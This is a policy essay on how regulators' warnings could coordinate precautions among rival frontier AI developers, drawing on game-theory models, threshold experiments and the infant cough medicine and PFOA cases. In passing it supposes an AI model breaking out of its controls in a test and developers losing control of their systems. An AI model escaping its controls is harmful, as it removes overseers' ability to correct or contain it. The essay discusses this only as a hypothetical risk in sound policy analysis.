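Basak and Zhou's regulator instead promises a single public message just before period 2. It issues an alert only if the bank is certain to fail, either because the state is bad or because it is medium and somebody has already attacked. Otherwise it announces that there is no alert.

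A rational player will therefore either attack at once or wait and then follow the alert. Anyone who means to attack in period 2 whatever the message is would do better to attack at once. A player who stays after an alert gets 0 when they could have had 1 − c.

Now take the worst case for a player who waits, in which the other is sure to attack at once. The waiting player gets 2 in the good state and 1 − c in the other two. With pG for the probability of the good state, waiting is better than attacking if

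2pG + (1 − c)(1 − pG) > 1, which means c < pG/(1 − pG).

When pG is 10%, the limit on c, the cost of waiting, is about 0.11. If waiting costs 0.10, its expected payoff is 1.01, compared with 1 for attacking, so waiting is better even for a player who is certain that the other will attack. If waiting costs 0.15, its expected payoff drops to 0.965 and the panic is possible again. The limit is 0.25 when pG is 20% and about 0.05 when pG is 5%. Below the limit, the only rational strategy is to wait and follow the alert, so both players wait and the alert sounds only in the bad state.

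When both players wait, "no alert" means exactly that the state isn't bad. The same news didn't prevent a panic at the start, but it does in period 2, because anyone who still has money in the bank has risked c to hear the message and wouldn't have done so if they planned to attack whatever it was.

Basak and Zhou extend the result to many players who can attack at any moment. The regulator can then keep c small by scheduling the alert soon. If players also receive news from elsewhere, the regulator has to schedule a new alert after each piece of news and before the next. Basak and Zhou compare the policy to bank stress tests, such as the American one of 2009. The authorities announced the procedures for that test on 10 February and published the results on 7 May.

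### Would the alert work on AI developers?

Basak and Zhou don't discuss AI, so the following application is not theirs. Suppose a few developers are already holding back a certain kind of model, and a regulator fears that this restraint will collapse. In Basak and Zhou's terms, abandoning the restraint is an attack. In the bad state, the restraint will collapse whatever these developers do, perhaps because a foreign company is about to publish an equally capable model. In the medium state, it lasts as long as no developer abandons it. In the good state, a developer is right to hold back even if a rival doesn't. The regulator promises to announce, on a fixed date in the near future, whether the restraint has failed. Each developer can hold back until then because it knows it will soon hear if a rival has stopped doing so.

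This alert covers both the hazard and the rivals' conduct, and it can only protect restraint that already exists. Basak and Zhou note that a regulator can't use it to persuade people to take an irreversible step, such as making an investment. A developer that has to spend heavily on new security would be taking such a step.

The good state may not exist. In the two-developer example in the previous section, a precaution taken by only one developer has no effect at any level of danger, so pG is zero and no wait is short enough. The alert is therefore more promising against a developer's loss of control over its own system than against a hacking tool that two companies could each sell.

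Developers' payoffs also differ from depositors'. A depositor who withdraws gets 1 whether or not the other one stays, but a developer that races while its rival holds back takes the rival's customers. If those customers are worth more to it than the restraint, it will race after learning there is no alert. In the two-developer example, this is true whenever the danger is below 20%. The alert can remove the fear that a rival will race first, but such a developer races to gain customers rather than out of fear.

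The regulator must also be able to see what developers are doing. Suppose it detects only some of the attacks that occur in the medium state. With the probabilities used above and a waiting cost of 0.05, a player who expects the other to attack will wait only if the regulator detects at least 93% of attacks. Even with no waiting cost, it would have to detect more than 87.5%. Such rates would be hard to achieve when companies can use a new model internally for months before anyone outside sees it, the kind of lag that Fudenberg and Koh include in their model of pacing. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, concluded from their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, that a slowdown would need tools for checking what companies report, much as nuclear arms control did.

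Close monitoring can do harm late in a race. Tan argues that a developer that learns its rival will soon be able to deploy artificial general intelligence may rush out an unsafe system first, because the winner takes everything. He expects verification to ease competition early on but trigger a rush at the end, so he would combine it with some way of sharing the prize.

Basak and Zhou's regulator doesn't have to bind itself to its rule, because it cares only about whether disaster happens and gains nothing by staying silent once the bank can't be saved. A government might well gain from silence, because if one of four developers stops holding back, an honest alert would lead the other three to follow at once, while silence might delay them for a few more months. Basak and Zhou concede that the alert is the wrong policy for a regulator that wants to delay or shrink an attack it can't prevent.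 And if developers suspect that officials would stay silent, they learn nothing from the absence of an alert and have no reason to wait to see whether one comes. A government would therefore have to commit to the rule in a way developers could believe.

Another problem is that developers can change their minds. If players could undo an attack, each might attack immediately and plan to return if no alert came. Their combined attacks could then trigger the alert even though nothing else was wrong. This is plausible for AI developers because they can start a training run and stop it later.

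*Informational Puts* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, 2024) avoids some of these limits. Its players can switch back and forth between two actions, though each can do so only occasionally. Its policymaker can care about how many players hold back and for how long. The policymaker stays silent while enough players hold back. If too many start to stop, it releases public information that will very probably make everyone slightly more confident but has a small chance of making everyone much more pessimistic. Players who expect this have no reason to stop holding back merely because others might. The policy works like a put option, which insures an investor against a falling price.

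Silence is enough only while players would hold back if they trusted the others to do the same. Koh and colleagues find that once players are so pessimistic about restraint that they would carry on whatever the others did, the policymaker has to provide early and precise information, and waiting makes its task harder. In the two-developer example, a developer that puts the danger at 10% is in that position, since continuing is better for it whatever its rival does. So officials who think developers underestimate a danger can't rely on a promise to speak later.

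The policy in *Informational Puts* requires a possible state in which holding back is right whatever the others do, as with pG above. It also requires that players cannot all switch at once, because the policymaker has to respond to the first departures before the rest follow. That may be hard with four or five developers, each of which can announce a release on any day.

### Warning early or warning late

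Early evidence is usually weak. If officials wait for better evidence, they will raise fewer false alarms, but the precaution may become more expensive in the meantime. In the two-developer example, joint precaution becomes possible once the danger reaches a threshold, which rises in proportion to k + g, the cost of the precaution plus the business at stake. Suppose officials could announce a danger of 25% today, when k + g is 8 and the threshold is 20%, but they wait a year until they can show that the danger is 35%. By then customers depend on the model, k + g has doubled to 16 and the threshold is 40%. The 35% warning is now too low to make joint precaution possible, although a 25% warning would have been enough a year earlier.

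A warning can also come too late for any amount of spending to help. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the files needed to run it, nobody can recall the copies. Barnett (2026) similarly argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. He recommends measures that preserve this ability and cost relatively little today.

False alarms can be dangerous too. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) reports that American and Soviet early-warning systems falsely detected a nuclear attack many times, and that some of these errors brought the world close to nuclear war. A retaliatory strike could not have been undone, but a developer that delays a release because of a false alarm loses some months of sales and can then go ahead.

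The strength of the evidence officials need should probably depend on what they ask developers to do. Weak evidence may justify asking for a short delay or an extra test, which developers can reverse if the danger turns out to be small. A demand to abandon a product line needs much stronger evidence. The argument for an early warning is weaker if nobody can say what new evidence would end the precaution, because developers will then treat a request for a short delay as permanent.

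Officials often don't know when the danger will arrive, either. In *Timing uncertainty in collective risk dilemmas encourages group reciprocation and polarization*, Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment in which groups had to reach a common target without knowing the deadline. With the deadline uncertain, players reciprocated one another's behaviour more and groups became more polarised. An uncertain date need not make people passive, then, though it may leave some contributing much more than others.

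### How exact a warning has to be

Several laboratory experiments show what groups do when they must pay to avoid a shared loss. In 2008 Milinski and colleagues put people into groups of six and gave each person €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it didn't, they had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of losing it all, depending on the treatment.

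*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the 90% version, reports that most of the original groups missed the target and that only about half reached it even at 90% risk. A player who paid an equal share of the target gave €20 and had €20 left. If nobody in the group paid, each player could expect to keep €36 at the lowest risk, so not paying was sensible. At 90% risk, each could expect to keep only €4. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that a higher risk increased contributions, but most groups fell just short, which is the worst way to fail because the players have paid for protection they don't get.

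Some of this was a failure to communicate. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* used a similar game with groups of 3, 7 and 11 players, and found that letting them exchange even very simple messages reversed the inaction.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let players communicate and varied what the players knew about the danger. They divided 400 students into groups of ten and assigned ten groups to each of four treatments. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few, each member lost a further sum. Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged an individual amount, neither of which was binding.

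- When students knew that the group needed 150 chips and that each would otherwise lose €15, 8 of 10 groups averted the loss.
- When they knew that the group needed 150 chips but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all 10 groups averted it.
- When the loss was €15 but the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200, no group averted the loss. One reduced its probability to 93%.
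- When both were uncertain, again no group averted the loss. Three groups reduced its probability to between 80% and 91%.

When the threshold was uncertain, students proposed higher targets but bought about half as many chips, an average of 77 per group compared with 151 when everything was certain. In the two treatments with a known threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. In the two with an uncertain threshold, 82% and 75% bought fewer than they had pledged.

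Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. They tested 500 students, again in groups of ten, with ten groups per treatment. Every treatment had an average threshold of 150 and a loss of €15.

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avert the loss | Other groups | Students who kept their pledge |
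|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | Both suffered the loss | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | All six had at least a 30% chance of averting it | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | All suffered the loss | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | All suffered the loss | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | One had a 7% chance of averting it | 18% |

(The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results so closely that they may describe the same groups, so they shouldn't count as a replication.)

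The value of one more chip explains the sudden collapse between the second and third rows. Suppose a group is within the uncertain range and a student considers buying another chip for €1. If the range is 10 chips wide, the chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the student. If the range is 20 chips wide, the reduction is 5 points, worth €0.75. The chip also pays the student €0.05, so its net cost is €0.95, and buying it stops being worthwhile once the range is wider than about 15.8 chips (15/0.95). Beyond that width, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, even though the group would still gain by paying for complete safety.

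These results suggest that developers may still act together if a warning leaves them unsure how bad the disaster would be. But if it leaves them unsure how much precaution would prevent the disaster, each may conclude that its own contribution will probably make no difference. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies the threshold experiments to frontier AI and says that cooperation collapses when either the location or the consequences of the threshold are uncertain. Barrett and Dannenberg's data support only the claim about location.

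A statement that frontier models are becoming dangerous gives developers less to act on than a statement that models able to break into a hospital network without human help shouldn't be on general sale. But officials can be that precise only if they know where the threshold is, and inventing one wouldn't remove the uncertainty. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted science to set their threshold because one chosen by politicians wouldn't be credible. When the threshold is very uncertain, Barrett and Dannenberg would rely on enforcement instead. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer with the help of trade restrictions on countries that stayed out. A regulator can likewise set a somewhat arbitrary threshold if it penalises companies that cross it, because developers will then respond to the penalty even if they doubt the threshold.

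An imprecise warning is still better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites evidence that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold. Whether officials should also give probabilities is less clear. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that some experiments found better results when groups knew the probabilities of the possible thresholds, while others found no significant difference.

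Companies might do better than the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's games, who each made only one purchase that counted, at the same time as everyone else. Companies can watch one another for years, write contracts, ask governments for rules and spread a precaution over many small steps.

In other ways companies have a harder problem. The students all had the same money and costs, and none of them could take business from the others. They knew the range of possible thresholds and that every value in it was equally likely, which nobody knows about frontier AI. Chips were also interchangeable, so a student who contributed more could make up for one who contributed less, whereas a developer that doubles spending on its own safeguards can't make up for a rival that releases a dangerous model. And the group bore the whole loss, so the experiments leave out losses to outsiders. We therefore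 can't infer anything about AI from the exact width of the range at which cooperation collapsed. The reasoning behind the collapse is more likely to carry over, because any company can ask whether its own precaution will make enough difference to be worth the cost.

### Why developers suspect officials of overstating

In the two-developer example, developers won't take the precaution unless they believe the danger is at least 20%, but society wants them to take it at a much lower danger. A regulator that believes the danger is 5% therefore has a reason to announce 25%. Developers know this and will discount the figure if they can't check it.

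Economists call such a message cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver can't verify it. It can still be informative when both sides want roughly the same thing. The further their interests diverge, the less the receiver can learn, and in the extreme case developers ignore every warning and officials have no reason to choose their words carefully. Koh and colleagues note that such a "babbling" equilibrium always exists when a policymaker can only talk. In some cases their policy works without any binding commitment, but only if people reliably understand the messages, even though they might fail to coordinate.

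A regulator can do better if it follows a fixed rule that developers know. This idea is the starting point of the theory of persuasion, which Basak and Zhou trace to a 2011 paper by Kamenica and Gentzkow. Suppose a hazard has a 10% chance of being real and is otherwise harmless. If it is real, disaster is certain unless developers act. They act if they believe there is at least a 20% chance that it is real.

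Out of 1,000 such cases, 100 are real and 900 are harmless. A regulator that warns in all 100 real cases can also warn in up to 400 harmless ones (44%) and still persuade developers. One warning in five is then true, so developers who hear a warning put the danger at 20%, which is just enough for them to act. If fiercer competition meant that developers acted only at 35%, the regulator could issue no more than about 286 warnings, of which about 186 could be false (21% of the harmless cases).

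A public body might prefer any precaution to none, and so warn about something it knows to be harmless, because people will blame it for a disaster but hardly notice a needless delay. Usually, though, it won't know whether the hazard is real. The same figures then measure how many honest mistakes it can make without losing credibility. If its tests also miss a fifth of the real hazards, the share of harmless cases in which it can warn drops from 44% to 36%.

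Those limits are generous because they assume that a developer acts as soon as its own estimate reaches the threshold. At exactly 20% in the two-developer example, a developer acts only if it is certain that its rival will too. The regulator therefore has to be more accurate when developers trust each other less. If each is 80% confident that the other will act, the warning has to raise their estimates of the danger to 25%, and the regulator can warn in no more than 33% of harmless cases. If each is 40% confident, the estimates have to reach 50% and the limit falls to 11%.

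The rule also has to be binding. A regulator that always prefers the precaution and decides case by case will warn all 1,000 times, so developers will learn nothing from the warnings, still put the danger at 10%, and carry on. Mengesha proposes a public registry that could help. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file dated plans in a common format, stating what they would do in a given scenario and what would trigger that response. Mengesha mainly wants organisations to see, compare and test one another's planned responses before a crisis, though he also expects the dated filings to discourage promises that nobody means to keep. A regulator that had filed its own threshold for a warning would find it harder to lower the threshold when convenient.

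### What a false alarm costs

Developers rarely know a regulator's rule for issuing warnings, so they have to infer it from past warnings. Suppose they think the regulator is either careful, warning in 10% of harmless cases, or alarmist, warning in 60%, and that both types warn of every real hazard. Developers start out 60% confident that theirs is careful. When it warns, they put the probability of a real hazard at 27%, which is enough for them to act if their threshold for acting is 20%.

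If the warning turns out to be false, the developers' confidence that the regulator is careful drops from 60% to 20%. They then put the danger at only 18% after the next warning and do nothing, even though the hazard may be real this time. If the regulator instead stays silent in the next case and no disaster follows, their confidence rises to 36%, and a later warning would raise their estimate of the danger to 21%, just enough to persuade them to act. In this example, a regulator can recover from one false alarm by staying silent when there is nothing to report.

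All this assumes that people can recognise a false alarm. If developers take the precaution and no disaster happens, they can't easily tell whether it worked or was never needed. A regulator can therefore lose trust even after a correct warning, and an alarmist regulator can claim credit whenever no disaster happens. Officials could help by naming in advance something they expect to observe even if the precaution works, such as a rise in attempted attacks.

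Mengesha expects false alarms to erode credibility and create pressure for weaker standards, and missed hazards to let harm accumulate unseen. He also thinks organisations keep their triggers vague because they fear setting them at the wrong level. If a regulator did the same with its warnings, nobody could prove them false, but developers couldn't tell how much precaution is enough.

### Evidence that a rival can check

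Some warnings come from developers rather than governments. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes two competing labs, each with a private early-warning system. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to share its warning evidence with the other. If one lab tells its rival that both should slow down, the rival may suspect a trick to get ahead.

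The paper describes a "hysteresis trap", named for the tendency of a system to stay as it was after conditions have changed. Each lab fears losing its place in the race, so it sets too high a threshold for acting on risk. Even compelling warnings then fail to produce coordinated safety work. A lab could accept the evidence completely and still not act, because the risk is below its threshold.

The other result is that selective disclosure can weaken a warning. A lab that wants its rival to take a warning seriously may share only the most alarming evidence, but a rival that expects this will trust the evidence less. The same applies to a regulator. If it publishes the one test in which a model broke out of its controls and leaves out forty in which it didn't, developers who learn of this will wonder whether its earlier warnings also left out evidence.

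According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself. This is probably because a lab has little to gain from an exaggeration that its rival will soon expose. A rival that is far behind can't repeat the test, so it has to take the claim on trust. It would also gain the most if the leader slowed down alone. A leading developer may discover a danger long before anyone else can confirm it, and a warning given that early is the least credible.

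A government testing body could shorten that gap by running the leader's test on other companies' models, or by giving those companies enough detail to run it themselves. A regulator that only repeats what the leader has disclosed adds little, because rivals will suspect that the leader shared only selected evidence. Being able to check a warning is even more useful to developers when official statements conflict, as those on encryption did in December 2026.

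The details that let a rival check a danger may also help it catch up. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that revealing rivals' capabilities makes developers compete harder if they discover they are close, and less if they discover they are far apart. Gan is more optimistic about complete openness. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. A regulator that shares one developer's evidence with its rivals falls between these cases, since it reveals part of what the leader knows and leaves the leader's other advantages intact. The regulator could reduce the risk of helping rivals catch up by sharing the test and its result without the method that made the model so capable, if the two can be separated.

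## Infant cough medicines and PFOA: two warnings with measured results

Nobody has yet measured the effect of a joint precaution by frontier AI developers, but two older American cases have measured results. In October 2007, eight weeks after a public advisory, the makers of infant cough and cold medicines together took them off the market. Between 2006 and 2015, eight chemical companies phased out PFOA, a long-lasting chemical used to make non-stick coatings, after a government agency publicly asked them to.

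### How the infant medicines came off the market

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines in the United States. On 1 March 2007 it received a petition about cough and cold medicines for children under six, according to the Federal Register (2007) notice of an October meeting of its expert advisers. On 15 August, in *Nonprescription Cough and Cold Medicine Use in Children* (2007), the FDA advised parents not to give these medicines to children under two unless a healthcare provider told them to. It also announced the October meeting, but it did not ask manufacturers to do anything.

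There was little new in the advice. In a press call transcribed in FDA (2008), Charles Ganley, who ran the office for non-prescription drugs, said that the agency had never endorsed these products for children under two. His colleague Lisa Mathis added that the associations of paediatricians and chest physicians had recommended against them in younger children for decades. So the main news for manufacturers in August was probably that outside experts would soon judge their products in public.

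The manufacturers' trade association, the Consumer Healthcare Products Association (CHPA), already wanted labels to read "do not use" for children under two. Drug Store News' *Rep. Waxman issues letter regarding pediatric cough and cold medicines* (2007) reported that on 3 October Henry Waxman, who chaired the House oversight committee, criticised CHPA for taking this position while several of its members still sold infant products. CHPA replied that its members had stopped advertising the infant products. The manufacturers may have needed a few weeks to organise a withdrawal. But they also looked like the developers in the two-developer example who sincerely endorse a warning and carry on because each would lose customers by stopping alone.

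On 11 October, a week before the meeting, the makers all withdrew their infant cough and cold medicines. CHPA's *Makers of OTC Cough and Cold Medicines Announce Voluntary Withdrawal* lists 14 products. Their makers included Johnson & Johnson, Wyeth, Novartis and Prestige Brands, according to PBS News Hour's *Drug Makers Pull Infant Cold Medicines* (2007). CHPA said the medicines were safe when parents used them as directed, and attributed the withdrawal to rare cases of misuse that led to overdoses. A single announcement on behalf of rival companies is a very clear sign that they acted jointly.

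At their meeting on 18 and 19 October, the advisers voted 21 to 1 against using the medicines in children under two and 13 to 9 against using them in children aged two to five. They voted 15 to 7 in favour of keeping them available for children aged six to eleven. Waxman called on the manufacturers to withdraw all the medicines for children under six, and they refused. CHPA's president told the trade paper Drug Store News, in *Will debate pull the plug on $659M in pediatric OTCs?*, that she didn't think the products would be withdrawn.

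In January 2008 FDA recommended that parents never give the medicines to children under two, and said it "strongly supports" the withdrawal. In October 2008 the manufacturers also agreed to print "do not use" for children under four on their labels. FDA chose not to object, although the new label conflicted with its existing rules. Peter Lurie of the consumer group Public Citizen called the label a political compromise in *Drug Industry Proposal for Cough and Cold Medications Will Not Protect Children* (2008), and told the trade publication Pink Sheet (2008) that the industry seemed to be trying to delay firmer action by FDA.

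### Fewer emergency visits

In *Cough and Cold Medication Adverse Events After Market Withdrawal and Labeling Revision* (*Pediatrics*, 2013), Hampton, Nguyen and colleagues estimated how many children under twelve visited emergency departments because a medicine had harmed them or because they had swallowed one unsupervised. They used records from 2004 to 2011 from 63 hospitals, chosen to represent emergency departments across the country. They then calculated what share of those visits involved cough and cold medicines. A share is more informative than a count because it allows for any general rise or fall in drug-related visits.

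For children under two, they compared the periods before and after the withdrawal. For older children, they compared the periods before and after the announcement of the new label a year later.

| Visits | Share before | Share after | Change in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Under 2, all** | 4.1% | 2.4% | −1.7 (−2.7 to −0.6) |
| **Under 2, adult gave the medicine** | 3.3% | 1.5% | −1.8 (−2.9 to −0.6) |
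| **Aged 2 to 3, all** | 9.5% | 6.5% | −3.0 (−5.4 to −0.6) |
| **Aged 2 to 3, adult gave the medicine** | 5.4% | 2.5% | −2.9 (−5.4 to −0.5) |
| **Aged 2 to 3, child took it unsupervised** | 10.8% | 8.2% | −2.6 (−5.3 to −0.01) |

Among children under two, the share of cases in which a child took the medicine unsupervised did not fall significantly. These cases made up 64% of the remaining visits for cough and cold medicines in that age group, and 89% among children aged two to three. The manufacturers had mostly addressed the other problem, which was parents deliberately giving the medicine. To reduce unsupervised cases, Hampton and colleagues suggest better packaging, such as bottles that restrict the flow of liquid.

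A second analysis looked at the figures quarter by quarter, to separate a sudden drop from a decline that was already under way. It found sudden drops at the time of each step and no significant trend before or after. Among cases in which an adult had given the medicine, the share fell by 70% for children under two and by 57% for those aged two to three. (These figures are unweighted counts from the hospitals that took part throughout, so they aren't national estimates.)

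Parents also don't seem to have switched to something equally harmful. Among children under two whose parents had given them a medicine, possible substitutes such as antihistamines and painkillers accounted for 4.8% of visits before the withdrawal and 5.0% after it.

The study excluded children who died before or during the visit, so we can't tell from it whether the withdrawal saved lives. It also can't separate the effect of the manufacturers' actions from the effect of the publicity and advice to parents that came at the same time.

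The results for older children help somewhat with the second problem. In October 2007 FDA's advisers had also voted against giving the medicines to four- and five-year-olds, but the manufacturers neither withdrew those products nor extended the 2008 label to that age. The share of visits in that group didn't change significantly. So the visits fell in the age groups for which the manufacturers acted, but not in the group with only an expert vote. This evidence is only suggestive, because the vote was close and FDA didn't turn it into advice to parents.

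Where an adult had given the medicine, the share fell by 54% after the announcement of the new label and by 55% after products were withdrawn from the shelves. The two figures cover different age groups, so they don't prove that a label works as well as a withdrawal. But an inexpensive joint step can apparently achieve a good deal if customers notice it.

### Eight companies and one chemical

PFOA was a harder problem because much of the harm fell on people who had never bought anything from the companies. According to its *Fact Sheet*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was concerned because PFOA persisted in the environment, was in the blood of the general American population, stayed in the body for a long time, and caused developmental and other harm in laboratory animals.

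EPA had worked on PFOA for years before it asked the industry to act. According to EPA's *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA)*, the agency published its concerns and the gaps in the evidence, and from 2003 negotiated to obtain the missing data, partly through enforceable agreements. In January 2005 it released a draft risk assessment, which compared levels in people's blood with levels that harmed animals. A year later, with that work still unfinished, it publicly invited eight companies to join a voluntary programme: Arkema, Asahi, Ciba (later part of BASF), Clariant, Daikin, 3M/Dyneon, DuPont and Solvay Solexis.

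Under the invitation, each company was to cut PFOA and related chemicals by 95% by 2010, both in plant emissions and in products, and to work towards eliminating them by 2015. All eight companies accepted by 1 March 2006. EPA (2006) set 2000 as the baseline year and gave the companies until 31 October 2006 to submit their starting figures. After that, they had to report publicly every October and agree on laboratory methods so that their reductions would be comparable.

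Four of the companies (Daikin, DuPont, 3M/Dyneon and Solvay Solexis) had met the 95% goal worldwide by 2010, according to interim results reported by ISHN, an industrial safety magazine. By the end of the programme, all eight companies said they had met its goals. Most had stopped making and importing the long-chain chemicals and switched to alternatives, and others had left the business.

These results are weaker evidence than the hospital figures. The companies reported them, and the public saw percentages while EPA received the confidential details. The programme had no comparison group like the four- and five-year-olds, and it measured how much PFOA the companies released, not how much harm they did.

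That difference matters because a company could meet its PFOA target whether or not its replacement was safe. Hampton and colleagues checked for harm from substitutes, but the PFOA targets didn't require anyone to do so. The industry had developed more than 150 replacements by the time of the interim results. The best known is GenX, which DuPont adopted for making non-stick coatings. Researchers later found it in the Cape Fear River in North Carolina, and EPA's assessment linked it to liver damage in animals. Critics therefore argue that the industry replaced a hazard that regulators had begun to understand with others that they hadn't.

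An AI warning that named one kind of model could have the same weakness. Developers might withhold that model and offer much of the same capability in another form, such as a smaller model with better tools. Officials could guard against this by defining the precaution in terms of the harm that attackers or accidents could cause, and then testing whatever developers sold in place of the withheld model.

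### Would the companies have acted anyway?

FDA's advisory was one of several pressures on the makers of infant cough medicines. The petition, newspaper coverage and Waxman's letter also preceded the withdrawal, and nobody can say how much each contributed. California Healthline's *Drug Makers Voluntarily Pull Infant Cough, Cold Medications Off Market* relayed a description of the withdrawal as a "pre-emptive strike". On that reading, the manufacturers gave up the infant products to protect the larger market for older children's products.

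That would make their motives less admirable, but the warning could still have had an effect. Decades of medical advice hadn't persuaded the manufacturers to withdraw the products, and they did so a week before a public meeting, which suggests that the meeting mattered. If they hadn't acted, FDA probably wouldn't have banned the products quickly. Ganley explained that the agency would have to amend its regulations to stop the sales for good.

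Many parents would probably have kept using the medicines despite the publicity if the products had stayed on sale. In a survey that Ganley cited, taken after the withdrawal and the meeting, 20% of parents of children under two planned to continue using them, 26% were undecided and 15% hadn't heard the news. A handful of manufacturers can stop selling a product more easily than officials can persuade millions of parents not to use it. Similarly, officials can warn every hospital about AI-assisted attacks, but only a few companies control the most capable models.

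The objection is stronger for PFOA. Because the baseline was the year 2000, reductions that companies had made before the invitation counted towards the target. A company that had already cut its emissions by 60% needed only another 35 percentage points. 3M had announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOA, so much of its reduction can't be an effect of a programme that began in 2006. DuPont had its own reasons to find a replacement, having settled a lawsuit brought by residents near its West Virginia plant and then a case in which EPA accused it of withholding information about the chemical's risks.

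The programme may still have sped up the slower companies and kept the others from reversing their progress. All eight met the target, but that doesn't show how much the programme contributed. Measuring its effect would require each company's trend before 2006 and, ideally, the records of similar companies that EPA didn't invite.

### Why rivals moved together, and whether AI developers would

In both cases, a precaution by one company could do some good even if the others did nothing. A plant that stops releasing PFOA no longer pollutes its own river. Some parents who couldn't find one brand of infant drops would have bought another, but probably not all. In the two-developer example, a lone precaution achieved nothing. The risk that a developer loses control of its own system is more like PFOA in this respect, while the risk from a hacking tool that several companies can sell is more like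 the two-developer example.

This also determines how much damage companies that don't take part can do. CHPA represented most manufacturers but not all, and EPA acknowledges that companies outside its programme may still produce, import and use PFOA. The precautions worked well enough without them. Frontier AI also has few leading companies, with five major developers in the United States, but a foreign rival or a freely downloadable model could undo their restraint more completely than one more brand of infant cough medicine could have undone the withdrawal.

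The infant products were also worth little to their makers. Prestige Brands (2007) reported that its quarterly revenue grew by 3% and would have grown by 4% without the withdrawal. According to Drug Store News, it set aside $1.1 million for returned goods and $0.8 million for unsaleable stock, together about 2% of that quarter's revenue. Its chief executive said that sales of its other children's remedies were holding up. In terms of the two-developer example, k was small, and because the rivals withdrew their products together, none could win the others' customers.

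CHPA fought to keep the cold medicines for older children. Liquid cold medicines as a whole brought in $659 million a year, not counting sales at Wal-Mart. The companies, the association and the regulator were the same as for the infant products, but more money was at stake and the experts were more divided (13 to 9, compared with 21 to 1 for the infant products), so we can't tell how much of the resistance was about money. Both differences are reasons to doubt that AI developers would respond as these companies did with the infant products. A frontier model is the main product of a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, and experts disagree about its dangers much more than they did about those of infant cough medicines.

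PFOA was more valuable to its users than infant drops were to theirs, but the companies could keep selling coatings if they found another way to make them. They had nine years, until 2015, to do so. A developer that holds back a model may similarly be able to sell a restricted version, but it is unlikely to get nine years, because competitors would have superseded the model many times by then.

Customers also lost little, because studies hadn't shown that the medicines worked better than a placebo in young children. Businesses give up more when they lose access to a frontier model, and those that wanted it for their own defence may be less safe without it.

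CHPA enabled the manufacturers to reach an agreement and announce it jointly. Several frontier developers also have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, though antitrust law limits what rivals can agree on there. For PFOA, EPA handled the coordination itself by giving eight companies the same terms and deadline. That approach may suit AI developers better, because each company can accept a government's terms without negotiating them with its competitors.

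Fear of regulation influenced the companies in both cases, even though neither agency was close to imposing a ban. FDA's rulemaking was slow. EPA had enforceable agreements about data, but its drinking-water values for PFOA were still only advisory in 2009, according to its *Basic Information*. The manufacturers of infant medicines faced a public verdict within a week, while EPA was steadily collecting evidence against the chemical companies' product. American AI developers face a less predictable government, which relies on voluntary testing but restricted Anthropic's exports by letter in June 2026, and European officials can fine them.

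Liability probably mattered more for PFOA, where DuPont had already paid to settle claims, than for cough medicines. A parent could at least tell from the bottle which cough medicine a child had taken. Someone harmed in an AI-assisted attack may never learn which model the attacker used, and the developer can blame the attacker. AI developers therefore have less reason to fear such claims, unless courts or legislatures decide that supplying the model is enough to make them liable.

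Both precautions were easy to describe, but only the one on infant cough medicines was easy to check. Anyone could look for infant drops in a shop, and FDA staff noticed some still on sale around Washington after the October meeting. Checking progress on PFOA required baselines, agreed laboratory methods and yearly reports, and even then outsiders depended on the companies' figures. With AI, outside testers can check whether a publicly available model refuses a dangerous request, but they can't easily see what a developer is training or using internally.

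Joint action on AI is therefore most plausible where the precaution resembles the withdrawal of infant cough medicines. For example, developers might all refuse to help with a narrow, dangerous biological task that few customers pay for, and let outsiders test the models they sell. A joint slowdown in training would cost them far more and be much harder to check, and a few companies outside the agreement could take the lead.

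## Commitments developers make before a warning

The makers of infant cough medicines could act together within weeks partly because they had little to lose. A frontier developer has far more to lose, so it needs good reason to believe its rivals will act too. In the two-developer example, a developer that learns of a 25% danger takes the precaution only if it is at least 80% confident that its rival will do the same. Officials can tell both developers about the danger, but most of that confidence has to come from the rival.

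An advance commitment is a promise, made before any warning, to take a stated precaution when a stated condition is met. Developers may find it easier to make such a promise early. Before a warning, none of them knows who will have the most capable model when it comes, so each can regard the others' promises as protection for itself. Once the warning comes, they know who is ahead, and therefore who would lose and who would gain from a pause.

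Suppose a developer promises that if one of its models can break into a hospital network without human help, it will sell that model only to customers it has vetted. A rival could rely on this promise if it came with five things:

- A trigger that others can recognise, such as a finding by a named testing body that the model has this ability.
- A stated action, such as closing general access within a week. "Appropriate measures" would not be enough.
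- A way to check, because a rival can't see who has access to the model.
- A cost for breaking the promise. As the two-developer example showed, a penalty lowers the level of danger at which joint precaution sustains itself.
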